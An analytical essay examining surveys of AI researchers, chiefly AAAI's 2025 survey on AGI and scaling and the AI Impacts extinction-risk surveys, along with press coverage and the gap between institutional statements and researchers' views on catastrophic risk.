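AAAI gave percentages for the questions on ethics and safety but not the number of people who answered them. The percentages suggest that about 160 people did, since 58.75% is exactly 94 out of 160 and 49.38% is 79 out of 160. The other figures also fit 160 answers, or 159 for two of them. That would be about a third of the 475 respondents, close to the share who answered on embodied AI. The numbers of people below are inferred from the percentages.

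| Answer | Share | People, if 160 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation is among the most pressing ethical challenges | 75% | 120 |
| Privacy is among them | 58.75% | 94 |
| Responsibility is among them | 49.38% | 79 |
| The two communities should coordinate better | 55.63% | 89 |
| Regulation is a key strategy for safety | 60.62% | 97 |
| Joint conferences would help collaboration | 76.25% | 122 |

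AAAI named only these three challenges and did not print the full list of options, so readers can't tell whether respondents could choose catastrophic risk or loss of control. If they could, fewer than half probably did, because AAAI presented these three as the top concerns. If neither was an option, the figures don't measure how many respondents were worried about them. The 75% for misinformation therefore doesn't show that researchers thought extinction mattered less.

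The survey also does not firmly establish majority support for better coordination. Even with a random sample of 160 people, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, so the true figure could be below half. The respondents were not a random sample, since 67.5% of them said the topic was relevant or very relevant to their own research.

In optional comments, one respondent complained that their students graduate and "do exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now". Some wanted legal accountability and enforceable safety standards, while others thought AI ethics was too vague and political.

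Answers to other chapters relate less directly to catastrophic risk. Three-quarters of respondents to the evaluation chapter agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research. If researchers don't trust their tests of ordinary performance, they have even less reason to trust a test meant to show that a system won't escape control. About half of respondents to the agents chapter saw security as a challenge for systems built from several language models.

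### What respondents said about AGI

The best-known result is that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported this as 76% of all 475 respondents, which is probably wrong because people answered only on the topics they chose. It is hard to guess which way this affected the result, since both enthusiasts and sceptics might have been keen to answer questions about AGI.

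RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reported that 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone would not be enough. On reasoning, 61.8% estimated that human-level performance would require at least 50% symbolic AI, an older approach in which programs follow explicit rules and logic. It isn't clear whether the 50% refers to code, computing or ideas. AAAI has also long been a home for symbolic researchers, who have relevant expertise but also a stake in the answer. The report's reasoning chapter suggests that the field might need to publicise the successes of formal methods better.

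The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. It concluded that researchers "strongly favor continuing development", which overstates the result. According to RTInsights, the majority included people who thought nobody could enforce a halt, which was also BCS's main objection to FLI's pause in 2023. The 70% could therefore include people who would welcome a halt but expected rivals to cheat. As many as 30% may have supported a halt, a large minority in a profession that would have to give up some of its own work.

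The condition was also demanding. RTInsights described it as waiting for methods to fully control AGI. A researcher who thinks it is impossible to fully control any complex system would see this as a permanent ban, but might have accepted a pause with a more modest condition.

Most respondents opposed halting AGI research, but 82% wanted AGI developed by private companies to be publicly owned. The Decoder wrote "publicly controlled", which is a weaker demand, because a government can control a power station through regulation without owning it. Either would be a radical change for companies that had raised billions of dollars to build AGI.

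van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, picked out a further result for readers interested in AI safety: 77% put designing AI with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of pursuing AGI directly, which 23% preferred. The question favoured the first answer, since few people would admit to wanting an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits. A company could also claim to be doing both. Van der Weij had not seen anyone else post about the report.

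### How the 76% became a "dead end"

The survey asked whether scaling would be enough to produce AGI, so a respondent could think that larger models were necessary for AGI, or very useful even without AGI, and still be among the 76%. Two news articles drew broader conclusions. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* said that most of the researchers believed technology companies had reached a dead end. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, called the result a "resounding rebuff" to the industry.

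Live Science also changed the subject of the question from "current approaches" to large language models. AFP's Barfield quoted the original words but linked them to LeCun, who had said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. Barfield wrote that most academics in the field appeared to support LeCun's view, but a third of the respondents were not academics. LeCun's claim is also narrower than the survey question, because current approaches in 2025 included systems that learn by trial and error or from video.

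Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had written about AI races for the first AIES conference, told AFP that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to take jobs at the companies developing them. Two-thirds of the survey's respondents work in academia, so its results partly reflect who chose to stay there. A survey of OpenAI's staff would have the opposite bias. He added that people should plan for AGI even if it arrives much later than company leaders expect, just as they would plan for aliens if there were a chance of them arriving by 2030.

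The coverage could also obscure the fact that some researchers who doubt scaling are worried about AI. Russell, for example, told Live Science that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive", and that companies could not afford to admit a mistake. Yet he had signed the pause letter and written the report's case for fearing loss of control. These positions are consistent because a different method could produce AGI and, as Dietterich and Horvitz had pointed out in 2015, AI can be dangerous without being especially intelligent.

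Panel members also disagreed about hype. In the survey, 79% of respondents said that public perceptions of AI's abilities did not match reality. Rodney Brooks, who chaired the chapter on that subject, told Gizmodo that much public discussion accepted the hype too readily. Henry Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimated the best systems, and that perceptions lagged "about a year or two behind the technology". Either view fits the 79% answer. Live Science treated the figure as further evidence of disappointment, and also reported that some respondents had pointed to OpenAI's failure to produce GPT-5, which the company then released that August.

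### The follow-up discussions

AAAI continued the project with a series of video discussions. The first was about AGI, which had once been mainly a worry of outsiders. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) lists Rossi as moderator and the speakers as Russell, Horvitz and Holger Hoos, who had helped chair the reasoning chapter. None of the three speakers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose researchers were the most likely to defend scaling.

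AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026) announced a second discussion in January, on perception and reality, and said the series would include practitioners from outside the report's team. Underline's *The Future of AI Research* offers six lectures from the series. Such discussions can explain what the chapters' authors meant, but not what the survey's respondents meant by AGI or current approaches.

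Brodsky's *Beyond big models* quotes Rossi as acknowledging that "different people mean different things when they talk about AGI". *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) went further and argued that talk of AGI had caused controversy in the field instead of giving it a shared goal.

### What models had done by late 2026

Rossi told Brodsky that some models could solve math problems at Olympiad gold-medal level but still failed at arithmetic a schoolchild could do. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

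Few experts had been confident of anything like this. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of them by 2040. A quarter gave a probability of 81%, and another quarter gave only 30%. It happened 14 years before that deadline, though this alone doesn't make a forecast of 30% wrong. The review also points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, so it is hard to know how much to trust their forecasts.

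The proofs are strong evidence against the view that AI can only repeat what it has read. They don't refute the 76%, partly because the survey didn't define "current approaches" and people disagree about what counts as one. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents, distinguishes between enlarging a single model and building systems in which models act as agents, and considers agents the more promising route to AGI. A sceptic of 2025 could therefore reasonably say that the recent successes came from new methods of training and organising models, not from scale. An enthusiast could reasonably reply that those methods already existed in 2025 and that companies have since scaled them up.

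The other difficulty is that AGI has to be good at most intellectual tasks, and mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture was translated into Lean, a proof-checking language, within a day of the models finding it. No program can check in the same way whether a research question is interesting. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both resulting papers.

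Before the test, twelve of the study's co-authors predicted how the agents would do. Seven put the chance of meeting the highest standard at 30% or less, and seven expected any failure to come from poor creativity and judgement. Their pessimism was justified, but two failures in July 2026 can't show that larger versions of the same systems would also fail. The Decoder's summary of the AGI chapter mentions other weaknesses, including long-term planning, continuous learning and memory of particular events. Progress on any of them would raise the same argument about whether it came from scale or a new idea.

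The survey question also had no deadline, so waiting could never prove the 76% right, though AGI built by scaling would prove them wrong. AAAI could fix this by asking its members whether a system built with specified methods will pass a specified set of tests by 2030. Repeating the original question, even with its vague terms, would also show whether members' views had changed after two years of progress. As of December 2026, AAAI does not seem to have done either.

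## How worried are AI researchers, compared with what their institutions say?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys seem to think an AI catastrophe is unlikely but possible. In 2023, about half the respondents to the best-known survey put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. Many of the codes and statements from their conferences and societies don't mention that possibility. Part of the difference comes from what researchers themselves worry about most, and there is little good evidence about what causes the rest.

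### The newest surveys

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers who answered a recent survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most capable AI. That looks like a change from 2023, when 35% of respondents to an AI Impacts survey thought slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity and 38% preferred faster progress. In another survey, covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour.

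But each survey had different questions and respondents. Someone can want slower progress and still oppose a halt to AGI research, which 70% of respondents opposed in AAAI's 2025 survey. People may also want slower progress because they worry about job losses or misinformation, so the preference alone doesn't show what they fear.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical than company staff about explosive growth. The most frequent worries were concentrated power and fast progress out of public view, both of which a company could cause without losing control of its AI. Interviews with 25 people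 can't show how common a view is, but these researchers took seriously a possibility that AAAI's panel had doubted in 2009.

A much lower figure, 3%, circulated in April 2026. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) took it from an article in Nature and concluded that public discussion was "badly miscalibrated". But if the 3% are people who named extinction as their main worry, many more researchers could also be worried about it, since a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still consider misinformation the bigger problem.

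AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024 but doesn't seem to have published the results, so researchers still rely on its 2023 figures. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared the answers of 241 language models with those of the 2023 respondents.

### The AI Impacts series

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML. In October 2023 it added ICLR, AAAI's conference, a second general AI conference and a journal, and wrote to every recent author whose address it could find. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18,459 of the addresses worked and 2,778 people (15%) responded, up from 738 in 2022. AI Impacts offered each respondent $50.

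Nearly all respondents answered two questions about very bad outcomes. For one, they had to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst category was 5% in all three surveys. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

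The other question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts wrote three versions and gave each person one at random.

| What causes the outcome | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | 661 |
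| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | 5% (14.4%) | 655 |

Opinions varied enormously. For the first version, the standard deviation in 2023 was 23 percentage points, larger than the mean itself.

### How can the median be 5% if so many people say 10% or more?

Of every 100 respondents to the 2023 question about long-run effects, about 42 gave extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%. Another 20 gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and the remaining 38 gave 10% or more, including about ten who gave at least 25%. The median answer was 5%, and the very high answers raised the mean to 9%.

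A newspaper could therefore correctly report either that researchers put the risk at 5% or that over a third put it at 10% or more. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher made news by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10% (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). That number alone would not have been unusual in 2023, but the ten-year deadline and the restriction to actual deaths make the claim much stronger.

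### How much does the wording matter?

The median answer was 10% for the version about loss of control and 5% for the other. This makes little sense, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the means differ by 3.2 percentage points, which is more than chance would usually produce, and the same pattern appeared in 2022. Perhaps people gave higher answers because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

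The doubling of the median is less dramatic than it looks, because only 51% of respondents to the loss-of-control version gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%. Adding a 100-year deadline made little difference, so most people either expected any disaster to come by then or paid little attention to the deadline.

Answers to other questions in the survey depended far more on the wording. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2116, although the two outcomes are nearly the same.

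Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. She added that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers.

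That is a good reply to the suggestion that people typed 5% when they meant something tiny. But it doesn't show whether they would still answer 5% after comparing it with the odds of other disasters. AI Impacts could test this by showing the comparison to a random half of its next respondents.

### Did worried people answer more often?

The low response rate to AI Impacts' 2023 survey leaves a lot of room for self-selection. About 1,560 respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more, but they made up only 8% of the people invited. If everyone who ignored the invitation was unworried, the median estimate among all those invited would be far below 5%.

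Self-selection can have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked nearly the same question before an event about existential risk, gave a median answer in the 40% to 60% range. Small changes to the question and two years of AI progress may explain some of the difference, but people who go to such an event are likely to be worried already.

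AI Impacts tried to avoid this selection bias by describing its subject as "the future of AI progress" and leaving risk out of the invitation. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. The best evidence against the bias is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had no obvious reason to promote the subject, also gave a median estimate of 5%.

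Some bias surely remains, but its direction is unclear. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates of extinction risk. Women were also less likely to respond, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

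### Objections from researchers who saw the questions

Dietterich, the former AAAI president, read the survey and declined to take part. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some made respondents assume machines would one day outperform people at everything. The second complaint is fair about the question on long-run effects, but the three versions of the extinction question didn't require that assumption, and their answers were no lower.

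Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out FAccT and AIES, where many ethics researchers publish. She also suspected that senior people were too busy to reply. Others distrusted the survey because some of its money came from effective altruism, a movement that prioritizes existential risk. Grace answered that funding for this work was easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone.

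Grace conceded two more serious points: that respondents may have been thinking of something other than literal extinction, since the question also covered permanent disempowerment, and that AI researchers are not skilled forecasters. Their answers to many questions also differ so widely that few can be close to the truth.

This makes the 5% a poor measure of the risk itself, but better evidence of what researchers believe. Grace's main defence was that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried.

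### Field's survey on why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind experts' estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. Of the respondents, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship as Field.

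Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements. Their answers tended to fall into two clusters, which Field called "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Those in the first cluster thought that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. Those in the second expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

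Many people don't fit neatly into either outlook. For instance, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought those risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think the public warnings are exaggerated and still want the problem studied.

Field also asked how well people knew some basic ideas in AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea behind Omohundro's argument about self-preservation. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, which Field's abstract wrongly reports as the share who had heard of it. The share who had never heard of an idea or had heard only its name was 63% for instrumental convergence, 58% for scalable oversight and 33% for the alignment problem itself.

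People familiar with AI safety ideas worried more. Among those who knew of scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggested that unfamiliarity might explain much of the scepticism. But the strongest correlation Field highlighted was about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in opinion. Worry may also lead people to read more about safety.

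A small experiment in the same survey gives the theory little support. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short texts, including a passage by Russell on alignment and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of them clearly changed people's opinions. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

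### Why might institutions sound different from their members?

Some of the apparent gap comes from wording. AAAI's 2009 panel called a large-scale loss of control unlikely. Someone who puts the probability at 5% could agree with that, but could hardly accept BCS's claim that AI "is not an existential threat". However, nobody seems to have asked the members of BCS, ACM or IEEE for a probability, and the views of authors at machine learning conferences are only a rough guide to theirs.

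Institutions that focus on near-term ethical concerns also share their researchers' priorities. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. In a separate question, 55% said people's worries about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research. Officers who reassure the public may feel that their members agree with them.

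Documents such as the NeurIPS and ACM codes don't mention loss of control at all, which is harder to explain. Researchers' median estimate was already 5% in 2016, two years before the current ACM code and seven before the NeurIPS one, so timing doesn't explain the omission.

Consensus rules could remove contested claims, though whether they shaped the codes at all is conjecture. Under a threshold like the 90% used at Asilomar, a call to give safety research higher priority would have failed, since 70% supported one in 2023. A statement of serious concern about false information would also have failed, since 86% shared that concern. Strict consensus should make a document vague about everything, so it doesn't explain why a code would list discrimination and omit loss of control. The Asilomar principles also mention existential risk, despite their 90% threshold.

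Committees may also attract people with particular views, and views differ widely between groups. In Field's results, safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. A committee of safety researchers would write a very different document from a committee of engineers, and IEEE's AGI chapter is a real example.

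Self-selection can therefore make an institution sound either more or less worried than its members. No survey seems to compare officers with ordinary members, and individual cases differ. Dietterich refused to answer the AI Impacts survey, while Selman, another former AAAI president, took part and is thanked by name. AAAI could easily test the idea by asking its council and a random sample of members the extinction question.

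Present harms are also easier to document, but researchers worry about harms that haven't been documented too. In 2023, 73% of those surveyed were substantially or extremely concerned about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Documentation may matter more to people drafting rules that someone has to enforce, but the surveys didn't cover drafters' reasons.

ACM's task force gave the only published reason, which was that AI principles were too specific for ACM's code. That reason did not concern consensus or evidence of harm.
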